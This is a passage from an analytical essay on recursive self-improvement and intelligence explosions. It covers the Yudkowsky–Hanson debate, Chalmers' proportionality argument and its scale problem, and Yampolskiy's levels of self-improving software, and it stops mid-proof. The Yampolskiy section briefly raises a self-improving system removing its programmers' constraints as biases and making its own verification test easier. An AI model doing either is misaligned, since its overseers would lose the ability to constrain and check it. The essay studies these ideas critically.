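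All of these can happen while the improver stays the same, so they count as weak self-improvement. Yudkowsky reserved *recursion* for an AI that redesigns its own cognitive algorithms, the processes that do its thinking. He placed ordinary knowledge, such as how gravity works, on one level, and knowledge about how to discover things, such as scientific method, on another. Beneath both are the brain's own algorithms, and beneath those is natural selection, which designed the brain. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms takes over the role natural selection played in humans, and he knew of no human activity that does the same.

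### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought that economies had been doing something very similar for a long time. People use tools to make better tools, and they use some of those to improve the first ones. He asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool has found a set of tools especially good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

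Hanson pointed out that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which tend to come from a large community of builders and users. Douglas Engelbart's team, whose inventions included the computer mouse, had come closest to the UberTool plan but didn't take over anything. Hanson asked why we should expect a small team of AI minds to outgrow the world when a small firm with mutually improving tools is so unlikely to do so. He also objected to calling only changes to "our mental architecture" recursive, since many innovations let people change things they couldn't usefully change before.

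Yudkowsky replied that inventing science is not the same as rewriting one's neural circuitry. Farming and industry changed what people knew and how many of them could specialise, but human brains remained roughly the same. Predicting a self-improving AI from economic history therefore means extrapolating from cases that lacked the crucial feedback. He thought people overlook this because they can observe the knowledge their brains produce but not the algorithms that produce it, and those algorithms vary visibly only when humans are compared with another species, such as chimpanzees.

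Hanson accepted that an AI's ability to change its own design would be new. But in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013) he argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, and that growth had suddenly and lastingly accelerated only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He therefore thought one more new factor was unlikely to cause a fourth acceleration. The first three also seemed to him to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and the gains had spread more equally each time.

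Hanson conceded that his three cases are weak evidence. If Yudkowsky is right that brains barely changed during two of them, farming and industry, we can't learn much from those two about what happens when the improver does change. The first case is more relevant to the dispute, but they interpret it differently. Yudkowsky credits better brain design, while Hanson thinks the decisive human advantage was culture, which helps a species little until it has enough language and other support for culture, and a great deal afterwards.

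Underlying this is a disagreement about how much intelligence depends on accumulated knowledge. Hanson expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content" and computing power, with new architectures as minor additions. If Hanson was right, a system better at making improvements would still have to acquire an enormous amount of specific knowledge, and a single project would struggle to outpace everyone else. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that it lies in being able to learn many things rather than already knowing them.

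The two sides of that disagreement are hard to separate. Yudkowsky places the scientific method in the content base because it is something people know, although it has plainly made people better at discovering things. Hall, who treats the scientific community as a mind that learns, could say that the community strongly improved itself over the same history. Yudkowsky's classification works only if the improver is the individual brain. That choice is reasonable for someone interested in what happens when brains, or their artificial equivalents, can change, but the historical facts don't require it.

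A process could also be strongly self-improving without being local. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's claim in the debate that some AI would probably make a "fast, local" leap far beyond everything around it, within weeks or hours. But many companies could improve their AIs recursively while copying one another's best ideas, which would be closer to the future Hanson expected. Yudkowsky partly answered this by arguing that the first rounds of improvement couldn't spread through human brains, since nobody can rewrite those. That would leave people behind, but not necessarily other AIs. According to a summary in the collected debate, Hanson gave a probability of under 1%, and Yudkowsky over 10%, that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful.

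When Hanson pressed him on what "recursive" meant, Yudkowsky gave the example of the chip maker Intel, whose engineers use existing computers to design new ones. He guessed that if they had received computers from ten years in the future, chips would have doubled in power every 17 months instead of every 18. He considered this feedback too weak to matter much. But if the engineers were themselves programs running on Intel's chips, the future computers would speed up their work enormously. Hanson answered that he didn't know where a "fractional" influence ends and a "tremendous" one begins, or how to define the difference outside a very simple model. He also noted that a chip expert, Jed Harris, seemed to think the engineers depended more on the latest chips than Yudkowsky claimed.

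## Chalmers' proportionality argument

Hanson had asked where weak feedback ends and tremendous feedback begins. Chalmers' 2010 argument contains a possible answer. Roughly, the feedback is strong enough if every increase in a machine's intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the machines it can design. He calls this the *proportionality thesis*. He set out his reasoning in numbered premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false, and most of the difficulty lies in the proportionality thesis.

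Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which makes it close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
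2. Extension: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three premises hold, there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost empty.

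Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so it doesn't matter whether the simulation would be conscious. He also argues that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it too. He gives this argument a secondary role because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and we would still find ourselves on one of the few planets where it had.

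The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to produce geniuses. Similarly, making a brain simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning seems extendible, since people who built an AI that way could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

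According to *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh quotes that remark about machine learning as an example of confusing intelligence at a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. The distinction is a good one, but it barely weakens the extension premise, where people make the improvements. It matters far more for amplification, where the machines have to make them.

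### The induction

The amplification premise is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI(1) and its creator, human or machine, AI(0). The difference in intelligence between them is δ, and one system is *significantly* more intelligent than another if the gap is at least δ. For every later n, AI(n+1) is a system that AI(n) creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI(n). The argument is then:

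1. If AI+ exists, so does AI(1).
2. Whenever AI(n) exists, AI(n+1) will exist too, absent defeaters.
3. If the series never ends, it will eventually reach AI++.

Step 1 is true by definition. Part of step 2 is too, since a system that can create a better one will do so unless a defeater stops it. But step 2 also requires that a significantly more intelligent system can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its own creator could have made. Chalmers derives this from the proportionality thesis, which supplies the assumption missing from Good's argument, that a better machine is also a better designer.

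Suppose that people score 100 on an intelligence scale and build a machine that scores 110. If δ is a fixed difference, the next machines score 120, 130 and so on. If δ is a fixed ratio, they score 121, 133.1 and so on. Chalmers suggests using a ratio and defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Otherwise an opponent could say that small increases, however many there are, don't have to add up to superintelligence.

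At 10% per generation, the series passes a hundredfold gain at generation 49. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow:

| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

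Both series begin with the same machine, so building an AI+ wouldn't tell us which of them we were in.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as the argument requires. People must be able to build a system of this type at the AI+ level, and each system must be able to produce a better one of the same type. The smaller the gain per generation, the more generations the thesis must hold for. At 1% per generation, a hundredfold gain takes 463 generations.

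Chalmers writes of systems *creating* other systems, so in his main argument the improver is one machine and the target is its successor. A program that edits itself would fit if each edited version counted as a new system. He allows for self-improvement when he says the process could in principle start well below the human level, with a system that can either improve itself or design others. In a footnote he gives Gödel machines, a theoretical design for self-improving programs, as an example. He isn't sure that any system less intelligent than people could keep such a process going, and considers people the clearest case of something that could start it.

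### The version without intelligence

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that one scale could cover both people and machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument for any cognitive capacity that systems can have more or less of. He uses these definitions:

- A *parameter* G gives every cognitive system a positive number. It might measure programming ability.
- G′(x) is the highest value of G that system x can give to a system it creates.
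- G *strictly tracks* another parameter H if, whenever system a has more G than system b, H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with 10% more G then has at least 10% more H.
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H.
- G is *self-amplifying* relative to x if G′(x) > G(x), and if G strictly tracks G′ among the systems downstream from x. These are the systems that x creates, the systems that those create, and so on, with G rising each time.

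Let AI(0) be "us", with G = 100, and suppose that G is self-amplifying relative to us. We can then create a system with more G than we have, say AI(1) with G = 110. The ratio δ is 1.1. Since AI(1) has 1.1 times as much G as we do, strict tracking implies that it has at least 1.1 times as much G′:

G′(AI(1)) ≥ 1.1 × G′(AI(0)) ≥ 1.1 × 110 = 121

So AI(1) can create an AI(2) with G = 121. The same reasoning applies to AI(2), and in general:

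G(AI(n+1)) ≥ δ × G(AI(n)), and therefore G(AI(n)) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI(0))

Each generation multiplies G by at least the first ratio, so G eventually passes any level you choose. If G also loosely tracks some capacity H that people care about, H eventually passes any level too.

Both parts of the definition of "self-amplifying" are necessary. If systems can create others with at most 90% of their own programming ability, G still strictly tracks G′, because a designer twice as good makes systems twice as good. But ability falls with each generation, from 100 to 90 to 81. Proportionality alone therefore doesn't produce an explosion. The first designer must also be able to create something better than itself.

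The derivation is weak in its first line, which uses strict tracking to compare us with a machine. Later lines compare machines with each other, and those machines might all have a similar design. The word "us" is also ambiguous, since it could mean one programmer or everyone who worked on AI(1). Good's comparison with "any man" has the same ambiguity.

Chalmers also allows two capacities to amplify each other, so that neither has to amplify itself alone. For example, programming ability might stall without scientific ability, while high levels of both lead to higher levels of each.

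### What could prevent it

Chalmers' argument for an intelligence explosion requires self-amplification, correlation and manifestation, and each can fail. *Structural obstacles* mean there is no suitable self-amplifying capacity. *Correlation obstacles* mean there is one, but it brings few other interesting capacities with it. *Manifestation obstacles* mean people or machines could create better systems but don't.

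Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious. Some are situational, such as disasters and shortages. He grants that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, though he expects energy to last for many generations of AI+. He thinks motivational obstacles are the most likely. People may not want to build AI+, or may prevent others from doing so. The machines may also decline to create successors, as a machine in Good's science fiction story did because it feared for its job. Chalmers discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the US government probably wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because that would make it more likely that a foreign power built AI+ first.

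The line between a defeater and a structural obstacle isn't always clear. Suppose a machine has worked out a better design but doesn't have enough chips to build it. We could say that it has the capacity to create a successor but a shortage stops it, in which case Chalmers' conclusion still holds. Or we could say that it lacks the capacity, in which case his premise is false. Chalmers notices this and says it won't matter much for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for forecasting, because "absent defeaters, there will be AI++" could be true in a world where chips are always scarce and AI++ never arrives.

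Chalmers considers three structural obstacles. Intelligence might have a ceiling just above our level, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to one. People might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, but he thinks the case for the first two premises suggests otherwise, at least for capacities such as programming. The third obstacle, which he calls perhaps the most serious, is that returns might diminish, as in the right-hand column of the table.

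### The dispute over diminishing returns

Chalmers argues directly for the proportionality thesis in only a few sentences. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, which would make the next increase considerably larger than 10%. He says that even among people, relatively small differences in design capacity seem to make a large difference to what they design. His example compares Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing important.

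The example shows that design ability can have large effects near a threshold. But the thesis is about the *intelligence* of what someone designs, and Turing's computers weren't more intelligent than other people's machines in the way that AI(2) must be more intelligent than AI(1). The example also covers only one step, while the thesis requires each later step to be just as large, even though the easier ideas may already be gone. Thorstad similarly judges that Chalmers gives too little support for the growth he assumes.

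Walsh suspects that the easier ideas do run out. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he writes that most AI systems so far have improved quickly at first and then with great difficulty, and he illustrates this with halving gains like those in the table. The problems a system must solve to advance may also get harder faster than the system gets better. Walsh calls this the "complexity brake", a term he borrows from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

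A process that falls short of proportionality can still continue. In a blog post, Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, considers machines whose rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of their intelligence. Going from 100 to 200 would then make progress only 15% faster. Intelligence would rise without limit, but only slightly faster than linearly. The post argues that machine design may well be like chess, where added computing power brings diminishing gains in skill.

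A system that improves by small steps might also get stuck at a point where every small change makes it worse. Chalmers replies that intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many paths to try, and that a designer can jump to a promising design without passing through the ones in between. Both points make getting stuck less likely, but they don't show that gains stay the same size.

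In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers' paper. By his count, seven were wholeheartedly sceptical, and three of those engaged with his premises in detail. Arkady Plotnitsky argued that the brain and its evolution may be too complex to reproduce, an objection to the equivalence premise. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can, and so can never create AI++. Chalmers answered that AI++ doesn't need to be such a machine. On the ordinary view that brains are computable, mice and Einstein belong to the same computational class, which may also include systems much more intelligent than Einstein.

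Drew McDermott came closest to challenging the proportionality thesis when he objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, since every increase must be at least δ. His reply is logically correct, but it shifts the disagreement to step 2 of the induction. If returns diminish, at some point AI(n) can't create anything that qualifies as AI(n+1), and step 2 is false. McDermott also said that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would probably come up with new methods.

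Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. He admitted he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. As a fallback, he asked readers to imagine a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Even if intelligence itself has nearly reached its limit, such speed and numbers might produce something close to AI++.

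This fallback assumes that fast, numerous minds can substitute for better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the same assumption in economists' models of research. Those models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and instead treats the share of research tasks that AI can do at all as separate from how much work it gets out of each computer. Chalmers' version is less vulnerable to this objection because he starts with geniuses, or with AI+. But adding more of them or speeding them up can't help if the next step needs an idea that none of them can have.

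Chalmers also reported a parody of Good's argument, prompted by a teacher's remark at a talk in Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion. Chalmers suggests that we may not be able to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The limits of the brain may also make the gains shrink. He thinks a defender of Good's argument can reply that AI design is different. That may be so, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form isn't enough to make the argument convincing. The defender needs evidence that proportionality holds for machine design and fails for teaching.

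In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes Chalmers' thesis and turns it into a question about returns on investment, namely how much an AI gets back by using its thinking to improve its own thinking. This question is broader than Chalmers' because the AI can invest in faster or additional computers as well as better designs. Yudkowsky works out a pessimistic case, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle", in which the return is only the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.908. When it adds this to the original 1,000 and invests again, it gets 6.915, and later returns barely change.

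On the optimistic side, Chalmers argues that human evolution didn't need exponentially more effort for each gain. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified, but it is some evidence that better minds weren't getting drastically harder to find in that range. As with his earlier appeal to evolution, though, the minds weren't designing their successors.

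### The scale problem

All the figures so far rely on the assumption that intelligence has units, as weight does. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one.

If machines can always create a successor with 10% more G, a machine with G = 100 can create one with 110, and a machine with G = 1,000 can create one with 1,100. Ten times the G brings ten times the G′, so G is self-amplifying. If we instead score the same machines by the base-10 logarithm of G, they score 2 and 3, and the best successors they can create score 2.041 and 3.041. The better machine's score is 1.5 times the other's, but its successor's score is only 1.49 times that of the other's successor. Strict tracking therefore fails, and the capacity is no longer self-amplifying, although the machines are the same. Starting from the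 first machine, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations when measured in G and 4,784 when measured by the logarithmic score.

Real measurements have this problem too. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University gives the example of Elo ratings, which rank chess players. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths on that basic measure gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so their progress is linear in Elo rating but exponential in the basic measure. Ord sees no obvious reason to prefer one description. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises the same doubt about predictions of accelerating intelligence in general.

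The definition of AI++ also depends on the scale. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100. If "as far beyond" refers to a difference, AI++ begins at 199, which a series growing by 10% per generation passes in eight generations. If it refers to a ratio, AI++ begins at 10,000, and the series takes 49 generations to get there.

Rescaling can create an explosion as well as remove one. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a response to Chalmers, Hutter (2012) imagines a world that consists only of chess. Perfect play has intelligence 1, and the best program at time t has intelligence I = t, so programs improve steadily until they reach perfection at t = 1. But if we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, the score is 2 when I is 0.5 and 100 when I is 0.99, and it approaches infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program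 at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5. Intelligence also has an upper limit on a general measure he helped devise, which averages an agent's performance over all possible environments, and he can't rule out that people are already fairly near it.

Some conclusions still hold when the measure is rescaled. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one goes to infinity by a certain date, so does the other. Hutter's two chess scales aren't similar, because one can't go above 1. Even with similar measures, growth can be faster than exponential on one but not on the other. Similarity doesn't help Chalmers much, since his conclusion is about machines far beyond us, not about infinity.

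His own answer is to consider only scales that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough for "far greater than human" to mean what it seems to mean. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. This is a fair answer to Dennett, but it doesn't solve the scale problem. We can judge intuitively that Einstein was more intelligent than a mouse, but not whether the step from AI(7) to AI(8) is as large as the step from AI(6) to AI(7), which is the kind of comparison the proportionality thesis makes.

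A more promising approach is to avoid the scale by relating quantities that people can count. Tadepalli does this in a model of AI research where the level of technology "has no natural units". One number in the model measures how much a better technology level raises the research done per unit of computing, and another measures how much harder it makes the next advance. Relabelling every technology level with its square halves both numbers, so neither means much alone, but their ratio stays the same. The condition for an explosion depends on ratios of this kind. One of them is the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when the total research effort doubles, and a value above one favours an explosion. The drawback is that this ratio describes research labour rather than intelligence.

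### Whether other capacities come too

Few people would care about an explosion in programming ability if it produced only programs. Chalmers lists capacities people do care about, including the capacity to do science, create weapons, bring about world peace and be happy. Most of these aren't self-amplifying. For example, being happier doesn't make a system better at creating happy systems. Such capacities will explode only if they depend in the right way on a self-amplifying capacity. Chalmers finds this more plausible for science than for happiness, and calls the general question open.

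People who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others, but Chalmers warns that this may not hold for machines, whose abilities may come in combinations that no human has.

Ord gives an example in which one measure becomes infinite but little else changes. Suppose we measure a system by the average time it works before making a mistake. If it becomes perfectly reliable on a certain date, this measure becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100%. He makes a similar point about the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in the test. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems might do much harder tasks with far less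 computation.

Chalmers asks only for loose tracking between G and the capacity H that people care about. This requirement is strong in one way but weak in another, because it does not constrain how fast H grows. Suppose H is the base-10 logarithm of G, and G starts at 100 and grows by 10% per generation. H doubles from 2 to 4 after 49 generations, and needs another 96 to double again. G loosely tracks H by Chalmers' definition, and H will eventually pass any level, but it grows too slowly to be called an explosion.

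The requirement is strong because H must be able to rise without limit. Skill at noughts and crosses cannot, for example, because no amount of programming ability will take a machine beyond perfect play. Chalmers can relax the requirement by asking only that H reach some level far above ours, but a capacity in which people are already near the maximum would still not meet it.

If a capacity H doesn't rise with G, Chalmers adds, the capacity to *create* systems with H still might. An expert programmer need not be happy, but might be able to build a system that is. The happy systems wouldn't have to be good designers, since they could be offshoots from the main series. But they would exist only if the designers chose to make them, so this version of the argument depends on the machines' motivations as well as their abilities.

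## Yampolskiy's three levels of self-improving software

Chalmers' argument covers any series of systems in which each designs the next, and he says little about their software. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, looked at the kinds of programs people were already writing in 2015 and asked what more a program would have to do to count as recursively self-improving. He distinguished three levels, which he called modification, improvement and recursive improvement. Like Yudkowsky, he called ordinary self-improvement "weak" and the recursive kind "strong".

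*Modification* covers programs that rewrite their code to disguise it, such as the viruses described earlier. Commercial software may do the same to stop competitors from finding out how it works. A disguised virus survives longer than an undisguised one, which could be called an improvement, but the gains don't build up because each rewritten copy is no better hidden than the last.

*Improvement* covers programs that tune themselves to their users or surroundings. Yampolskiy's main example is the genetic algorithm. A delivery company might start with fifty random settings for its route planner, run each on last week's deliveries, keep the ten that give the shortest routes, and mix and slightly alter those ten to make fifty new ones. After a few hundred rounds the routes may be much shorter. The total distance driven is the fitness function, the score that decides which settings survive.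 Genetic programming evolves code in the same way, often in a language of interchangeable blocks so that every new program will at least run. A program might also move memory from a component that gains little from it to one that would gain more, which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro calls the "balance drive".

Yampolskiy thinks such changes are unlikely to turn an algorithm into a fundamentally more capable one. He expects large gains at first, while there is "low-hanging fruit", then smaller and rarer ones.

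With *recursive improvement*, each new version should be better at optimising future versions than the original algorithm was. Yampolskiy adds that only this kind could replace the original algorithm with a completely different approach, and do so more than once. In 2015 he called it a "purely theoretical concept" and knew of no working example. In 2026, Der Spiegel quoted Anthropic as writing that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". By then the term was familiar enough that OpenAI used the abbreviation RSI in an article without explaining it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed this and suggested that RSI was the company's "new AGI".

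### The self-optimising compiler

Yampolskiy illustrates the limits of ordinary self-improvement with an optimiser, a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster, cutting the time it takes to process some large program from 120 seconds to 100. The second might make it only 3% faster, cutting the time to about 97 seconds. After a few more passes with even smaller gains, the process reaches a *fixed point*, a program that the optimiser returns unchanged.

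Repeated self-optimisation stalls because an optimiser's output must do the same thing as its input, only faster. As Yudkowsky pointed out, an optimiser therefore can't gain new techniques by optimising itself. A second pass can still help if the first has created new opportunities. For example, once the optimiser has replaced a calculation with its answer, it may find that a later check on that answer is unnecessary. Yudkowsky's time-limited compiler, whose gains levelled off at 25%, did slightly better only because it used its extra speed to search for longer.

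The percentages are illustrative. Yampolskiy introduces them with "perhaps" and cites a 2012 essay by Francis Heylighen. He has in mind a supercompiler, which Valentin Turchin (1986) described as producing a new program that is a "self-sufficient model of the old one". Running a supercompiler on itself proved difficult. A decade later, Nemytykh, Pinchuk and Turchin (1996) presented the first model that could do so, but they had to restrict the language it accepted.

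Yudkowsky compares the self-optimising compiler to an investor who buys a single bond. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from his debate with Hanson, he imagines someone with $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest who reinvests 80% of the interest. The holding grows by 4% a year and reaches about $148,000 after ten years, because the reinvested interest also earns interest. By contrast, the compiler gets a one-time gain that it can't reinvest. In the comments on the post, he adds that a process applied to itself can "bottleneck for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded.

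Compilers do keep getting better when a programmer adds features to each version. *Compiler Quest*, a programming tutorial, starts from a primitive compiler whose "only redeeming quality is that it can build itself". Its language is so unpleasant that the programmer can bear to write only a few improvements in it, but each improved compiler makes the next features easier to write. Each version also accepts a richer language than the last, so its behaviour changes, which an optimiser must avoid. The ideas for the new features come from the programmer, not the compiler.

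### Buying memory and engineering it

Almost any program does better with more memory, a faster processor or a better network connection. Yampolskiy doesn't count these gains as recursive because they leave the program no better at improving itself. The program would qualify only if it invented a faster kind of memory for itself instead of buying more of an existing kind.

A program that spends $1,000 on memory learns nothing about making memory, and another $1,000 buys the same thing again. If the program instead designs a faster type of memory, it gains something it couldn't have bought, and what it learned may help it design the next one.

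However, the definition concerns what a gain does, and this test is based on where the gain comes from. Bought memory could let a program compare larger designs and find an improvement it would otherwise have missed. A program could also design faster memory and use it only to load web pages more quickly. Yampolskiy weakens his own example right after giving it, by saying that better hardware will probably just speed a system up and that becoming better at improvement takes new algorithms. Faster memory is hardware even if the program designed it. The example therefore works only if designing the memory, or having it, makes the program better at finding its next improvement.

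Yampolskiy cites Hall, who suggests that an AI would do better to earn money from useful work and spend it on hardware or software than to try to improve itself directly, since it couldn't compete with a company like Intel. If Hall is right, an AI could become much more capable for some time without any recursion in Yampolskiy's sense.

### Further distinctions

Yampolskiy also sorts recursive systems by who makes the changes. In *direct* recursive improvement, the system makes all of them itself. In *indirect* recursive improvement, it shares the work with human scientists or other AI systems. In his first example of the indirect kind, scientists were already using better and better software tools to write better AI, but he said that "we can't really talk about self-improvement" there because the scientists themselves remained unenhanced. This objection weakens as AI takes over more of the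 work, because the scientists then contribute less.

Systems can also differ in how they find their changes. One method is brute force, in which the system considers every possible string of code up to some length and picks one that it can prove to be an improvement. This would find a better program if one existed within that length, but it is hopeless in practice. A string of 100 bits holds only a dozen or so characters of text, yet there are about 10^30 such strings, and checking a trillion of them per second would take 40 billion years. The other method is to work like a scientist or engineer, using existing knowledge to design a replacement and then testing it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents study their own failures before proposing a change, is much closer to the second method. Yampolskiy considered the fundamental open problem of the field to be whether any system can deliberately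 invent something more capable than itself.

Yampolskiy also asks how many improvements a system can make. The simplest recursive system would make one fundamental improvement and stop. Others might make many, and he leaves open whether any could make infinitely many.

Finally, some parts of the system may have to stay the same. Yampolskiy suggests the goals and the module that verifies new versions, and compares them to DNA sequences that related species share almost unchanged. Fixed goals would keep later versions working on the same problem, and a fixed verifier would prevent the system from making its own test easier. But he also thinks a system that becomes more rational may remove constraints its programmers added, as if they were biases.

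Another difficulty is that a proof of safety applies only to the code it was written for, so someone has to redo it after every change. Yampolskiy suspects that this is easier when the change is small. If so, the systems he places at the top level would benefit least, since they may replace most of their code from one generation to the next. Keeping the verifier fixed also causes a problem, because a system that outgrows its test can no longer determine which of its new versions is better.

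He also asks whether a system can improve while cut off from the outside world, whether people can pause it, and whether it can improve without ever becoming less intelligent. The last may be impossible if the system can reach a better design only by going through worse ones.

### Do the levels hold together?

Yampolskiy says he classifies software by how much self-modification it involves, but his levels don't follow that order. A virus can rewrite nearly all of its code and stay on the bottom level because the changes don't improve it, while a program that usefully adjusts one number is on the level above.

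The bottom level also excludes improvement by definition, so a program that improves itself doesn't belong to it, even though it has modified itself. Yampolskiy concedes in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* that recursive improvement is a subset of improvement, which is a subset of modification, but says he will "treat them as separate classes". This is harmless in a survey, but if a regulation used the same definitions, a rule about self-modifying software could fail to cover software that improves itself.

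Learning to learn is harder to classify. Yampolskiy places it on the middle level, together with "metareasoning" and "metalearning", but says that these terms refer either to learning algorithms that modify themselves or to choosing the best algorithm for a type of problem, which are quite different. A program can pick one of five learning methods for each new task without changing any of them or its way of choosing. But if it rewrites its own learning method, it changes what produces its later improvements, which sounds like improving its ability to improve.

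Yampolskiy seems to agree elsewhere in the same paper, where he credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement, beginning with a 1987 thesis in which genetic programming works on itself to evolve better genetic programming. He also mentions a neural network, built in 2001 by Schmidhuber's former student Sepp Hochreiter, that learned an excellent learning algorithm for the narrow domain of quadratic functions. The paper therefore places learning to learn on the middle level in one passage and among the algorithms for recursive self-improvement in another. Yampolskiy also writes that no working recursive software is known to exist. Perhaps he means that these programs had the right structure but never improved themselves very much. In that case, whether a program belongs on the top level depends on its results as well as its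 structure.

The top level actually combines three requirements:

- The system gets better at improving itself.
- It can replace its whole algorithm with a different one, repeatedly.
- Its gains don't diminish, and become "more substantial with time".

None of these guarantees the others. The postcode program that learned to use a smaller step became slightly better at improving itself, but it kept its algorithm and soon stopped improving. A program could replace its whole method of reading handwriting without changing the routine that finds and tests new methods. In Yudkowsky's example of human knowledge, gains kept growing for a long time although the brains that produced them hardly changed. Someone who says that a system has reached Yampolskiy's top level could therefore mean any of three things.

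The requirement about diminishing returns also conflicts with much of what Yampolskiy says about limits. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, he repeats that a truly recursive system would not have diminishing returns, then argues that physics limits computation and the available matter limits intelligence. Some problems, such as draughts, also have a perfect solution. If a score can't go above 1,000, a system can gain ten points at most a hundred times, so its gains must eventually shrink or stop.

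These claims could both be true if gains don't diminish for a very long time. Yampolskiy does think we are probably far from any limit, so a system could look superintelligent to us long before it reached one. But then the middle and top levels differ only in how far a system gets before its gains diminish, and a program making early, easy gains might look the same as a recursive one. He also says it isn't obvious whether an advanced system would improve faster because it is more capable, or a new one would because more easy improvements remain. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a definition in which the gains grow.

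Yampolskiy's "convergence theory" has a similar problem. It predicts that recursive systems aiming at superintelligence will all end up with the same design, whatever they started from. If intelligence has a maximum, they will reach it by different routes and then shrink their code to gain speed, until each becomes the smallest program with that ability. He allows that this may not happen if intelligence has no maximum, or if several programs tie for smallest. So the theory applies only if returns eventually diminish. Recursive systems would then reach a fixed point, like the compiler he uses to illustrate the level below, though they would improve much more first.

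Yampolskiy generalizes from the trade-offs of general-purpose software to the claim that "No change is strictly an improvement", and asks how we should compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. If the claim were literally true, no software could reach even the middle level. Such comparisons are difficult for general intelligence, but the compiler is a counterexample to the universal claim if it gives the same outputs in less time and uses no more memory.

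### The impossibility proof

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that no program can intentionally carry out recursive self-improvement:

1. Let R be a program that can't solve a certain problem.
2. Suppose that R changes its own code and can then solve the problem.
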